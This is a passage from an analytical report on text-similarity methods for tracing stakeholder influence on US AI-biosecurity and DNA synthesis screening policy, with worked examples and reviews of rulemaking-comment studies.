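- **C**, a paraphrase of A: *Providers shall retain gene purchase documentation for no less than eight years.*
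- **D**, a request on another subject: *To the extent permitted by applicable law, suppliers must screen every customer.*
- **E**, a provision on yet another subject: *To the extent permitted by applicable law, agencies may waive this requirement.*

A and B differ by one word, although it is an important one, because most DNA orders never raise a flag.

Software lists every run of *n* consecutive words in each sentence, including runs that overlap. With *n* = 3, a twelve-word sentence has ten runs.

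| Starting word | Run in A | Run in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | suppliers must keep | suppliers must keep | Yes |
| 2 | must keep records | must keep records | Yes |
| 3 | keep records of | keep records of | Yes |
| 4 | records of every | records of every | Yes |
| 5 | of every synthetic | of every flagged | No |
| 6 | every synthetic DNA | every flagged DNA | No |
| 7 | synthetic DNA order | flagged DNA order | No |
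| 8 | DNA order for | DNA order for | Yes |
| 9 | order for eight | order for eight | Yes |
| 10 | for eight years | for eight years | Yes |

Jaccard similarity is the number of shared runs divided by the number of distinct runs in the two texts together:

*J*(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 7 / (7 + 3 + 3) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54

Changing one word removed three of the ten runs. Longer windows are even stricter. Judge-Lord's ten-word window would find no match here, because the longest run that A and B share is six words. A ten-word window suits his purpose of finding form letters, but it would miss many edited provisions. Jaccard similarity also falls when the documents differ in length. If officials copied one sentence from a 40-page submission, the score would be close to zero, because the submission adds thousands of runs to the denominator. Dividing the number of shared runs by the number of runs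 in the provision avoids this, and gives 7/10 = 0.70 for the example.

**Smith-Waterman local alignment.** This algorithm looks for the best-matching passage in two texts and tolerates small edits inside it. It fills in a grid in which cell (*i*, *j*) holds the best score for any alignment ending at word *i* of one text and word *j* of the other:

*H*(*i*, *j*) = max{0, *H*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *s*, *H*(*i*−1, *j*) − *g*, *H*(*i*, *j*−1) − *g*}

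Here *s* is 2 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ, and *g*, the penalty for skipping a word, is 1. Researchers can choose other values. The zero lets an alignment start at any point. For A and B, the score rises by 2 for each of the first six words, reaching 12, and drops to 11 where "synthetic" meets "flagged". It then rises by 2 for each of the last five words, ending at 21 out of a possible 24.

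The algorithm is good at finding an edited passage inside a long document, but it is slow. Judge-Lord points out that if a drafter swaps two sections, the algorithm will find only one of them, whereas a word window finds both.

**TF-IDF cosine similarity.** The initials stand for "term frequency, inverse document frequency". The measure ignores word order and gives more weight to rare words. A word's weight is the number of times it occurs in the text multiplied by ln(*N*/*df*), where *N* is the number of texts in the collection and *df* is the number that contain the word. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights:

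cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ*uᵢvᵢ* / (√Σ*uᵢ*² × √Σ*vᵢ*²)

The five sentences serve as the collection. Six of the words that A and B share ("suppliers", "must", "every", "for", "eight", "years") occur in three sentences, so each has a weight of ln(5/3) = 0.511. The other five ("keep", "records", "of", "DNA", "order") occur in two, so each has a weight of ln(5/2) = 0.916. "Synthetic" and "flagged" occur once each and have a weight of ln 5 = 1.609. The numerator is 6 × 0.511² + 5 × 0.916² ≈ 5.76. Each square root in the denominator contains the same 5.76 plus 1.609² for the unshared word, or 8.35. The similarity is 5.76/8.35 ≈ 0.69.

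Because this measure ignores word order, it can find a passage that a drafter has thoroughly rearranged. But it also gives a perfect score of 1 to the pair "suppliers must notify agencies" and "agencies must notify suppliers," even though they place the duty on different parties.

To make **sentence embeddings**, a neural network turns each sentence into a list of several hundred numbers. The network is trained to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The researcher then compares the lists by cosine, as before. The calculation can't be done by hand, but the method can match "retain documentation" with "keep records".

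Xing, Hackinen and Carenini (2023), in *Tracing Influence at Scale*, tested several measures on 160 pairs, each made up of a comment excerpt and an agency response. Law students rated how relevant the comment was to the response. A measure related to TF-IDF gave low scores to many pairs that the students considered highly relevant. Scores from an off-the-shelf embedding model correlated at 0.70 with the students' ratings, and the correlation rose to 0.79 after the researchers trained the model on rulemaking documents. They converted each cosine similarity into a probability of a match with exp(−*α*(1 − cos)), setting *α* to 50. A cosine of 0.98 becomes a probability of 0.37, and one of 0.90 becomes 0.007. The formula has to be that steep because off-the-shelf embeddings give almost any two regulatory passages a high score. Kim and colleagues drew their pairs from subsections with a cosine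 of at least 0.85, and their readers still judged 51% of them to be unrelated.

**Language-model matching.** A researcher can also ask a language model whether a provision addresses a request, or the reverse. In Xing and colleagues' test, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.82 with the students' ratings, and later models are cheaper and better. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 42.3 million comments, using embeddings to find candidate pairs, a small trained model to discard the unlikely ones, and a larger model to judge the rest.

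Such a pipeline has no similarity formula, so researchers measure its error rate. Precision is the share of reported matches that are real, recall is the share of real matches that the pipeline reports, and *F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). *F*₁ was 0.49 with embeddings alone and 0.69 with the small model. In a docket where the agency had cited comments by number, the full pipeline recovered 88% of the known links. However, the small model's *F*₁ was below 0.1 at six agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, where it could be tested on at most 25 confirmed matches. AI biosecurity policy has even fewer confirmed matches, so a researcher would need to check the pipeline's results by hand.

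### A paraphrase and a legal phrase

The other sentences show the two ways in which word matching most often goes wrong.

| Pair | Shared three-word runs (Jaccard) | Smith-Waterman, out of 24 | TF-IDF cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: request and edited provision | 7/13 = 0.54 | 21 | 0.69 |
| A and C: request and its paraphrase | 0/20 = 0 | 4 | 0.06 |
| D and E: different subjects, same legal phrase | 5/15 = 0.33 | 14 | 0.39 |

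A and C contain almost the same request, but they share only the words "for", "eight" and "years" and have no three-word sequence in common. The best alignment is "eight years", which scores 2 + 2 = 4. The cosine is (3 × 0.511²) / (2.89 × 4.91) ≈ 0.06, where 2.89 and 4.91 are the two square roots.

D and E are unrelated, but their first seven words are the same. The pair therefore shares five three-word runs, has an alignment score of 7 × 2 = 14, and has a cosine of (7 × 0.916²) / (3.44 × 4.34) ≈ 0.39. A researcher who ranked pairs by any of these measures would investigate this shared legal phrase before a real match.

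Paraphrase is common. Spangher and colleagues used a model to classify matched comments on provisions that agencies changed between the draft and final rule. The model classified 10.8% of cases as adopting the comment's wording and another 11.8% as adopting its substance in different words. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. A method that detects only shared wording would therefore miss slightly more than half of the apparent uptake.

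High similarity scores can mislead even when the match is real. The association that asked for sentence A got a record-keeping rule, but the rule exempts nearly all orders from the association's customers. Fan and Yao had this problem when they used similarity scores to separate editorial changes from substantive ones. A blind check by human readers showed that the scores were unreliable for this, although the readers agreed closely with the language model on which comments addressed which obligations.

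### Boilerplate and baselines

The simplest way to reduce false matches is to delete boilerplate before comparing texts. Kim and colleagues listed section headings that usually introduce boilerplate and removed the 26,055 subsections (of 175,736) that had them. Executive orders need the same treatment. Executive Order 14292 has a 44-word disclaimer near the end saying that it creates no enforceable rights, which presidents attach to almost every order. An algorithm that looked for the longest shared passage would return this disclaimer instead of the sections on DNA.

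Submissions also contain boilerplate. The request for information on the AI Action Plan asked respondents to state that the government could reuse their submissions without attribution. This shared statement produces text matches between submissions from groups that may agree on nothing else. It also means that officials who copied from a submission did not have to acknowledge it.

TF-IDF discounts boilerplate automatically if the collection is large enough. For example, if D and E belong to a collection of 1,000 provisions, and each word of the legal phrase occurs in 500 of them while every other word occurs in 10, the legal words weigh ln 2 = 0.69 each and the others ln 100 = 4.61. The cosine then falls from 0.39 to (7 × 0.69²) / (7 × 0.69² + 5 × 4.61²) ≈ 0.03.

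Even after this, any two documents about DNA screening will look somewhat alike, so a raw similarity score means little without a baseline. One baseline is the final text's similarity to submissions from people who wanted something else. Another is the submission's similarity to the previous official text. If a submission scores 0.40 against the final policy and 0.38 against the version before it, the policy moved towards the submission by only 0.02. Schneider and Baltz's movement score is based on the same reasoning.

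The analysis also needs a baseline rate of revision, because agencies change drafts for their own reasons. Among obligations in Fan and Yao's sample that fewer than five commenters addressed, 51.5% changed between the proposed and final rules. A change that follows a request is weak evidence of influence unless it resembles the request in some specific way.

### Johns Hopkins and the AI Action Plan

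The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a good test case because a stakeholder publicly linked itself to one of its provisions. The plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), would require all institutions with federal science funding to use DNA suppliers that have "robust" sequence screening and customer verification. It also calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", that is, on suppliers' own statements that they comply.

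Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes including this provision as one of the centre's main recommendations. The guide adds that the funding and enforcement elements mirror Executive Order 14292, which renewed the funding requirement of Executive Order 14110. Both statements are accurate, but the overlap with earlier orders makes it very hard to infer from the recommendation that the centre influenced the provision.

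The centre's submission, *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025), is dated 15 March 2025. The table compares it with the plan and the two orders, using the Federal Register (2023) text for the earlier order and the White House text for the later one.

| Element | Order 14110, October 2023 | Centre's submission, March 2025 | Order 14292, May 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
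|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funding tied to suppliers that screen | Yes | Asks the government to keep it | Yes | Yes |
| Research covered | Life sciences | Life sciences | Life sciences | All "scientific research" |
| Proof of compliance | Attestation, given as an example | Describes self-attestation, requests no change | Enforcement terms in grants and contracts | Enforcement instead of attestation |
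| Data sharing between suppliers to spot bad customers | No | No | No | Yes |

Sequence matching easily connects the two orders. They share an identical run of 18 words, which starts with the twelve-word phrase about "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, and another of 14 words about buying through suppliers that follow the framework. A ten-word window would find nine matches in the first run and five in the second.

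The plan's screening provision, by contrast, shares no run longer than three words with the DNA passages of either order, or with the part of the submission about the framework. The runs it does share are phrases like "nucleic acid synthesis", which anyone writing about the subject has to use. The provision clearly restates a requirement that had been official policy since 2023, but its wording alone would suggest that it had no earlier source, which makes it a real example of the paraphrase problem.

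Comparing the centre's requests with the plan is more informative. The centre asked the administration to "preserve and reaffirm" the 2024 framework, extend its deadline by a couple of months, and consider asking stakeholders what guidance they needed. It asked for screening to remain federal policy, and the plan kept it. But the centre did not ask the government to replace attestation with enforcement, which is the biggest difference between the plan and the 2023 policy.

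### Why a common source blocks the inference

A match between a submission and a policy is evidence of influence only if the match would have been less likely without the submission. The funding condition fails this test because both orders and the 2024 framework already contained it. The centre's submission cites the 2023 order and describes the condition in detail. Officials writing the plan could have taken the condition from either order or the framework, and would probably have included it without the submission. Enforcement also has an official source, since the May order required OSTP to put penalties into the new framework, including up to five years without federal life-science grants.

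An earlier stakeholder may have influenced the common source itself. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's CSET, notes that a federal advisory board on biosecurity had been recommending mandatory screening long before the 2023 order. The Johns Hopkins centre, or anyone else active then, could have influenced the original requirement. Comparing documents from 2025 cannot detect that influence, so the evidence would have to come from the drafting of the earlier texts.

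Rival submissions weaken the inference further. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's first request for the plan was to "bolster" the screening framework, according to NTI's announcement. NTI's *Public Comment Response to RFI* also calls for "robust nucleic acid synthesis screening", close to the plan's "robust nucleic acid sequence screening". The wording is slightly stronger evidence for NTI's influence than for Johns Hopkins's, but it depends on "robust", a popular adjective. ARI's recommendations of 9 July 2025 match the plan's rejection of attestation more closely than either organisation's submission. In them, ARI criticised the Biden administration's reliance on suppliers' self-attestation and called for verification beyond "paper compliance". The plan came out two weeks later, so ARI's document may have arrived after the passage was settled.

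### Scoring only what is new

A better design removes inherited material before comparing anything. Let *F* be the set of elements in the final provision (requirements, definitions, numbers and distinctive phrases) and *O* the set already in the last official text. The researcher scores only the new elements, *F* \ *O*, and searches for them in every submission, including those of groups that claim no credit. A new element that appears in many submissions reveals little about any one of them, so the design borrows its weighting from TF-IDF:

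score(*S*) = Σ ln(*M*/*m*), summed over the new elements that submission *S* contains

An element adds ln(*M*/*m*), where *M* is the number of submissions and *m* is the number that contain the element. With 10,000 submissions, an element found in only one adds ln 10,000 = 9.2, one found in 2,000 adds ln 5 = 1.6, and one found in all of them adds nothing. If those 2,000 submissions come from a single campaign, the researcher should count them as one, as Judge-Lord does, or the campaign's success will not show up in the results.

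Applying this design to the plan's screening provision, with Executive Order 14292 as the last official text, removes the funding condition and the general demand for enforcement. It leaves the extension from life-science research to all scientific research and the explicit rejection of voluntary attestation. The centre's submission asked for neither change, so it would score zero on this provision.

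The centre has a better case for having influenced the plan's next biosecurity recommendation, which asks OSTP to convene government and industry to develop a way for DNA suppliers to share data about potentially malicious customers. None of the earlier texts in the table contains this recommendation. Hopkins's guide says it was one of the centre's main recommendations for the revised screening framework, and explains that sharing data would help to catch a customer who splits a dangerous sequence between several suppliers. Before treating this as evidence of influence, a researcher would need to find a copy of the centre's recommendation dated before 23 July 2025 and search everyone else's submissions for the same idea. If only the centre suggested it, the match would deserve serious attention.

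This design cannot detect influence that preserves existing policy. After Executive Order 14110 was revoked, nobody outside government knew in March 2025 whether the framework would survive, and the centre reported many questions about whether it was still in force. If officials were planning to abandon screening and the centre's submission changed their minds before the May order, that would be influence of the most important kind. It would leave no new wording, because it would keep a requirement that already existed. Only evidence about what officials intended in March could reveal it.

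### When language models write both sides

All of these comparisons assume that people rarely arrive at the same distinctive wording independently. Language models weaken that assumption, because two people who give the same model similar instructions can get similar sentences without any contact with each other. Spangher and colleagues report that the public is beginning to use models to draft comments, and that at least seven federal agencies use AI tools to analyse comments. They also describe agencies using models to refine proposals. The AI Action Plan urges agencies to adopt AI faster, including for "streamlining public interactions". The Johns Hopkins submission includes two illustrations generated by Grok 3, although this is not evidence that a model wrote any of its text.

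False matches become more likely when officials and commenters both draft with language models. If a DNA supplier and an agency official separately ask the same model for a clause on customer checks and both accept its suggestion, the submission and the policy may share a 15-word run even if the official never read the submission. A search of earlier policy texts will not reveal the model as the common source.

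Rewording by AI models can also hide real connections. A campaign that once sent 10,000 copies of a letter can now send 10,000 differently worded versions that may not share a single ten-word sequence. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies should flag near-duplicate AI comments submitted by a single entity, but this would miss versions with little wording in common. Similarly, an official who asks a model to summarise a think tank's argument and draft a clause from the summary may be acting on the think tank's advice without using any of its words. Matching texts by meaning would help in both cases, but it would also produce more false matches between people who simply agree.

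Spangher and colleagues asked models how proposed rules should change and compared the answers with real public comments. Only 18 to 30% of the models' feedback corresponded to points that people had made. The models criticised proposals broadly, with fewer citations and specifics and less personal experience. Most models' feedback also overlapped more with some groups' claims than with others', covering up to 68% of claims from government commenters and as little as 26% of those from labour unions. Industry was also among the groups with the most overlap. If an agency used such a model to draft policy, the text could move towards industry's requests without any company having influenced it, and a study of preference attainment would record the changes as industry successes.

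A researcher can partly correct for this by building another baseline. The researcher gives several current models the last official text, asks them to draft the revised provision without showing them any submissions, and repeats this many times. Wording that regularly appears in these drafts should count for little, just like boilerplate. Details that the models never produce are more informative, especially an unusual number, a rare citation or a copied mistake. The check is imperfect because the researcher will seldom know which model an official used or what instructions it was given. It is unnecessary for older texts such as the 2010 HHS guidance, because neither officials nor commenters had such models then.

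## What studies of public comments have found

US agencies publish comments alongside the draft and final versions of their rules, so researchers have studied comments on a larger scale than any other kind of lobbying. The biggest studies cover financial, environmental and AI policy rather than biosecurity. Most of them do not measure influence itself, and the results depend on which part of the final document the researchers examine.

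A final rule consists of a preamble and binding text that amends the Code of Federal Regulations. In the preamble, the agency explains the rule, summarises the comments and gives its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. An agency can quote a company at length in the preamble without changing the binding text.

### Wealth and the Dodd-Frank rules

For *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (2024), Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues collected all 264,709 comments on the rules that implemented the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened American financial regulation. The comments came from 239 dockets at seven agencies. They matched 52,672 of the comments to 5,869 organisations whose wealth appeared in databases of banks, listed companies and non-profits, and compared these organisations with about 27,000 similar ones that had not commented.

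Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment. Profit-seeking ones were too, with 12% of commercial banks commenting on at least one rule, compared with 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of non-profits outside banking.

The team measured a comment's success by counting the words it shared with the final rule in runs of at least ten words, excluding text already in the draft. Comments from wealthier companies scored higher. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a relationship runs through an intermediate factor. Technical and legal sophistication accounted for much of the link between wealth and success, while campaign donations and lobbying spending did not. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 extra matching words in the final rule. Non-profits with more volunteers did no better than others.

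The count includes the preamble as well as the binding text, so if a regulator quotes 60 words of a bank's argument to reject it, the bank's score rises by 60. The researchers also acknowledge that a common source could explain a match.

They checked their measure by reading the highest-scoring comments, which had often led to real changes. An advocacy group called Occupy the SEC asked the SEC to close an insider-trading loophole by extending restrictions on banks' investments to those of their top employees, and the SEC did so. The highest-scoring comment, from a law firm acting for the US Chamber of Commerce and others, included a marked-up copy of the draft rule, and the SEC adopted several of the edits. But these are extreme cases, and a modest score may come entirely from the preamble.

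### Acknowledgement without change

Love (2026), in *Hearing, not heeding*, examined the binding text separately, using software to compare the meaning of provisions in 854 draft and final rules. Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the requirements. Agencies were especially likely to cite well-resourced groups whose comments they went on to reject, so counting citations would especially exaggerate those groups' success. The other third came with a change, but the agency may have planned it anyway.

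Two earlier studies of the SEC, both described by Carpenter and colleagues, measured different outcomes. Ban and You found that organisations that put more resources into lobbying were more likely to be named in the preamble. Rashin examined thousands of comments and found no correlation between an organisation's resources and its ability to secure policy changes. These findings are compatible, because the SEC can name an organisation without making the changes it wants. The SEC study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found a similar gap for academics, auditors and lawyers. The SEC cited their letters far more often than their success would predict, apparently to support decisions that went against the positions in those letters.

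Even when the text changes, the change may be small. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, but significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy.

### Donations, coalitions and former officials

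Commenters who appear independent may have financial ties to each other. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues combined comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of donations by large companies' foundations. A non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company in the year after receiving a donation from the company's foundation. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than other non-profits' comments were. When a recent recipient had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment, and the agency was more likely to cite the company.

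Companies may be buying support, or they may be funding non-profits that already agree with them and can then afford to comment. Comments from the same company and non-profit were more alike just after a donation than at other times, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. But a company might also time its donation for when a rule comes up on which the two agree. In either case, officials who do not know about the donation will overrate the non-profit's independence. A researcher who finds a DNA supplier and a think tank making the same request should therefore check whether one funds the other before counting them as independent.

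The third result concerns the agency's discussion, so it measures the agency's attention. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comments that Count* that similar wording in the discussion does not show whether the agency adopted the company's position or only discussed it.

*The Limits of the Revolving Door*, by Dwidar and Thomas, cites Dwidar's earlier finding that agencies favour recommendations from coalitions of varied organisations over those from coalitions dominated by business. The June 2026 open letter on DNA screening came from a varied coalition. Such coalitions may succeed because their variety persuades officials, or because they form around proposals that few people oppose.

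Dwidar and Thomas also tested whether hiring lobbyists who used to work in government helps interest groups. They took a random sample of 50 groups, stratified by policy area, and collected the 1,849 comments those groups submitted on 1,674 proposed rules between 2000 and 2016. They used plagiarism-detection software to count the words that each comment shared with the final rule in runs of at least six words. Comments shared 176 words on average, but some shared thousands. Comments from groups that employed more former officials did not share more words with the final rules.

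This is weak evidence about biosecurity policy. Only 49 of the 749 lobbyists in the sample had come from a federal agency, and most of the other former officials had worked in Congress or the White House. The sample also contains no think tanks or charitable foundations, where many biosecurity specialists work. The measure would also miss a former official who persuaded old colleagues by telephone.

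Lobbying can continue after the comment period, when the White House budget office reviews a major rule. Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. According to Carpenter and colleagues' summary, rules were more likely to change when more business groups lobbied the office. The study covers a stage that comment studies miss, but controversial rules may attract both more lobbyists and more revisions. The finding also does not apply directly to the 2024 screening framework or NSTM-6, because neither went through notice and comment.

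### Following single obligations

In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* (2026), Leahey argued that researchers should track each instruction about what someone must, must not or may do, rather than use whole documents as the unit of analysis. A study that records only whether a rule changed cannot show whether a supplier's objection to one clause succeeded.

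Leahey's software extracted obligations from 954 pairs of proposed and final rules. Only 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared and about 2,050 reappeared modified, while the final rules contained about 6,700 obligations with no counterpart in the proposed rules. Leahey concludes that notice and comment works more like a filter than like line-by-line editing. Obligations that survived hardly ever changed between "must" and "may".

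Fan and Yao also counted obligations, but in environmental rules, and found very different results. Their software classified only 1.6% of obligations as dropped and 27.4% as substantially modified. The two studies cover different rules, but their matching methods probably explain much of the gap. Leahey's method compares grammatical structure, so it can record a thoroughly reworded obligation as removed. Fan and Yao's method compares meaning and has a fairly low threshold for a match, so it may match a removed obligation to another clause on the same subject. A human reader therefore needs to check any claim that an agency "deleted" a provision, because the requirement may reappear elsewhere in different words.

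Fan and Yao also linked the obligations to a sample of 70,075 comments, which addressed only 684 of the 12,243 proposed obligations. Those with five or more commenters changed 69.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the rest. But this could be because controversial rules attract more comments and also change more. Within the same rulemaking, the odds of a change were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87), which is compatible with no difference.

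Agencies changed 62.3% of the obligations that commenters opposed and 68.3% of those that commenters supported. If comments caused most revisions, the opposed obligations should have changed more often. The comparison is rough because some obligations had both opponents and supporters, but it gives reason to doubt that agencies simply respond to the balance of opinion.

Counting the obligations in a screening policy can miss changes in what those obligations cover. Fan and Yao leave out clauses that only restate definitions, and a method that searches for words like "must" will tend to miss definitions too. When OSTP narrowed its definition of a sequence of concern in 2024, suppliers still had to screen for sequences of concern, so a count of obligations could show no change even though the duty had become much smaller. Researchers should track definitions and numbers as well as commands.

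The SEC study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog tracked positions on individual questions in 417 rules proposed between 1995 and 2024. Companies agreed with the SEC's proposals 64% of the time and retail investors 39%. When at least 80% of responding companies took one side of a question and at least 80% of responding retail investors took the other, the retail investors were about 4.4 percentage points less likely to get the outcome they wanted. Retail investors' views matched dropped provisions better than adopted ones. The researchers suggest that an agency facing strong objections may find it easier to abandon a provision than to rewrite it.

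Du and colleagues come closest to attributing particular changes to particular letters. They studied 25 SEC rules on corporate governance and more than 6,600 comment letters. For each material change between the proposal and the final rule, they identified the letters the SEC cited in discussing it and recorded whether the change went in the direction each commenter sought. Compared with academics' letters, those from public companies received 69.4% more citations and were linked to more changes in the direction the companies sought.

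Du and colleagues use share prices to address the possibility that the SEC might propose strict rules that it always intends to soften. Investors would then expect the softening, so prices should not react to it. But when a company's letter had won a change that favoured managers, its shares fell by about 0.7% relative to the market over three days, while shares of companies whose letters had not won such a change rose by about 0.7%. This suggests that investors had not fully expected the result, but it does not show that the letters caused it. The SEC may have decided on the change for its own reasons, or after a private meeting, and then cited the letters that supported it.

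| Study | Outcome measured | What else could explain a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | Words from a comment that appear in the preamble or binding text | The agency quoted the comment to reject it |
| Bertrand and colleagues | Similarity between a company's comment and the agency's discussion | The agency discussed the argument but did not accept it |
| Dwidar and Thomas | Words shared with the final rule | Both used standard legal phrases |
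| Haeder and Yackee | Change during White House review | Controversial rules attract lobbying and revision |
| Love | Citations that come with a change to binding text | The agency had already planned the change |
| Fan and Yao | Revision of obligations that commenters addressed | The revision had another cause, or went against the commenters |
| CLS Blue Sky Blog | Agreement between a stated position and the outcome | Officials already held that view |
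| Du and colleagues | Changes that match a letter cited in support of them | The agency cited letters that suited its decision |

### What commenters on AI policy cite

Tran and colleagues published the most relevant study of AI policy in November 2026. They searched the Federal Register for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "frontier model", then kept 40 dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. These dockets had received 13,698 comments. The team removed comments shorter than two pages, near-duplicates and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments.

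A language model extracted the sources each comment cited. The researchers then classified the sources and the commenters, and used regression to compare comments of equal length. The figures below are the regression estimates for a comment of average length.

| Commenter | Expected citations | Compared with business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | 2.40 times |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 2.32 times |
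| Government body | 8.6 | 2.15 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.67 times |
| Business | 4.0 | 1 |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.62 times |

Slightly more than half of the sources cited were websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses, although they often represent the same firms. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their experience and leave the legal case to their associations. About 42% of citations to research were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter.

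Businesses did not cite their own work more than other commenters did, contrary to the team's expectation and to earlier research on the food industry. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 55.8% cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them produced 54.8% of the 3,817 self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Universities' own work made up 40.3% of the research papers they cited, compared with 15.6% for businesses. Most of businesses' citations of their own research (64.1%) were to preprints, but there were only 117 such citations.

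Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the theory of "information capture", in which companies gain control of regulators by flooding them with technical material. The evidence for this conclusion is limited because a company can supply a lot of technical information without citing anything, for example by describing its own test results. The researchers also call civil society groups "honest brokers" who keep policy options open, because those groups cite many kinds of source. But a comment can cite 40 varied sources in support of a single option, and the researchers acknowledge not recording which options each comment endorsed.

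Tran and colleagues measured the evidence commenters submitted, not its effect on policy. For a citation to influence a provision, an official has to come across the evidence, believe it and write something different because of it. Suppose a university cites ten papers on screening software, while a DNA supplier cites none but reports how many false alarms its staff review each week. If officials lengthen the screening window because of the supplier's figure, the university would still count as the larger source of evidence in the study. The researchers say they had no outcome to test because many of the dockets have not produced regulation. But every docket did produce some response, so a follow-up study could look for the cited sources in those documents. That would show which evidence the agencies acknowledged, but not whether it changed their minds.

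The paper does not list its 40 dockets, so it is unclear whether any are about biology. One of its regression tables counts only 26, perhaps because the others had no comments left after filtering. None of the search terms concerns biology or DNA, so the search would probably have missed the HHS screening guidance. It could have found NIST's guidance on the misuse of AI models, which covers biological weapons. The corpus probably includes the request for information on the AI Action Plan, because the researchers downloaded comments from the federal office that posted the responses to it. The results combine all topics, so they do not show what biosecurity specialists cite or how their citations compare with those of AI companies.

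### Biosecurity texts with a draft, comments and a later version

A before-and-after comparison requires a draft, comments on that draft and a later version. Three texts on AI biosecurity or DNA screening meet this requirement, at least in part.

| Text | Draft | Later version | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First HHS screening guidance | November 2009 | Final, October 2010 | HHS summarised the comments in its final notice |
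| Revised HHS screening guidance | April 2022 | Final, October 2023 | HHS gives only a partial explanation of its changes |
| NIST AI 800-1, on misuse of AI models | July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 | No final version as of August 2025 |

In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, also asked for views on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. That request does not qualify because it came before any draft, but the answers could still help explain the guidance on chemical and biological misuse that NIST published three months later.

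The revised HHS guidance has the best records. The website for HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) has both rounds of comments and summaries of the updates. In one summary, HHS explains how the 2020 comments prompted it to consider certain changes and justifies them. This is close to the reasoned response that a binding rule would require. But it is the agency's own account, and Love's results are a reason to check it against the texts.

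### Three changes to the HHS guidance

HHS's 2009 draft applied to suppliers of double-stranded DNA "200 base pairs (bps) or greater in length", whereas the final version covered double-stranded orders of any length. The comments are a plausible cause of this change, since HHS had conceded to commenters that the 200-base-pair figure was arbitrary.

The protocol that five large suppliers announced just before the draft is also a plausible common source. It committed them to screening every synthetic gene order. HHS may have been following established industry practice, in which case the suppliers could have influenced the change through their protocol rather than through any comment. The original submissions or HHS's internal drafts might settle the question.

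In 2010 HHS rejected requests to cover short single-stranded DNA. The 2022 draft covered it, and HHS changed the title from "Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA" to "Synthetic Oligonucleotides", a term for short strands of DNA or RNA. Commenters had asked for this coverage in 2009 and 2010, but their comments may not have influenced the change.

In its request for information, HHS (2020) itself reopened the question of whether to go beyond double-stranded DNA, writing that "rapid and continued advances" in synthesis technology made it necessary to reassess the risks from time to time. Commenters who answered yes were agreeing with an idea HHS had already raised. Their support could still have been decisive if officials were undecided, and so could opposition from suppliers if it had been strong enough. HHS attributes the new draft to both public comments and developments in biotechnology, without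 separating the two. To separate their effects, a researcher would need to know which way officials were leaning before the comments arrived.

Between the 2022 draft and the 2023 final version, HHS changed "Synthetic Oligonucleotides" to "Synthetic Nucleic Acids" in the title of its guidance. This is the easiest of the three changes to investigate, because HHS has posted the public comments it received on the draft. "Oligonucleotides" was a poor label for guidance that also covers long pieces of DNA. If a commenter pointed this out and proposed the new term, that comment would be a good candidate for the cause. If nobody did, the correction probably came from inside government. The change is minor in either case, since a better title does not by itself alter what suppliers have to do.

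### Two groups that saw their advice in NIST's second draft

NIST AI 800-1 is a set of guidelines for AI developers on how to stop people from misusing powerful models. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published the first draft in July 2024 and the second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST, 2025), in January 2025. When it released the second draft, NIST (2025) wrote that stakeholder input had "meaningfully strengthened" the guidelines. More than 70 experts had given feedback, according to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), an article that its publisher later updated.

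At least two commenters said that the revised text reflected their advice. The AI Alliance, which represents companies and research institutions, wrote that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations". In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback. Even if both descriptions are accurate, they show only that the commenters got changes they wanted (preference attainment), not that their comments caused those changes (influence).

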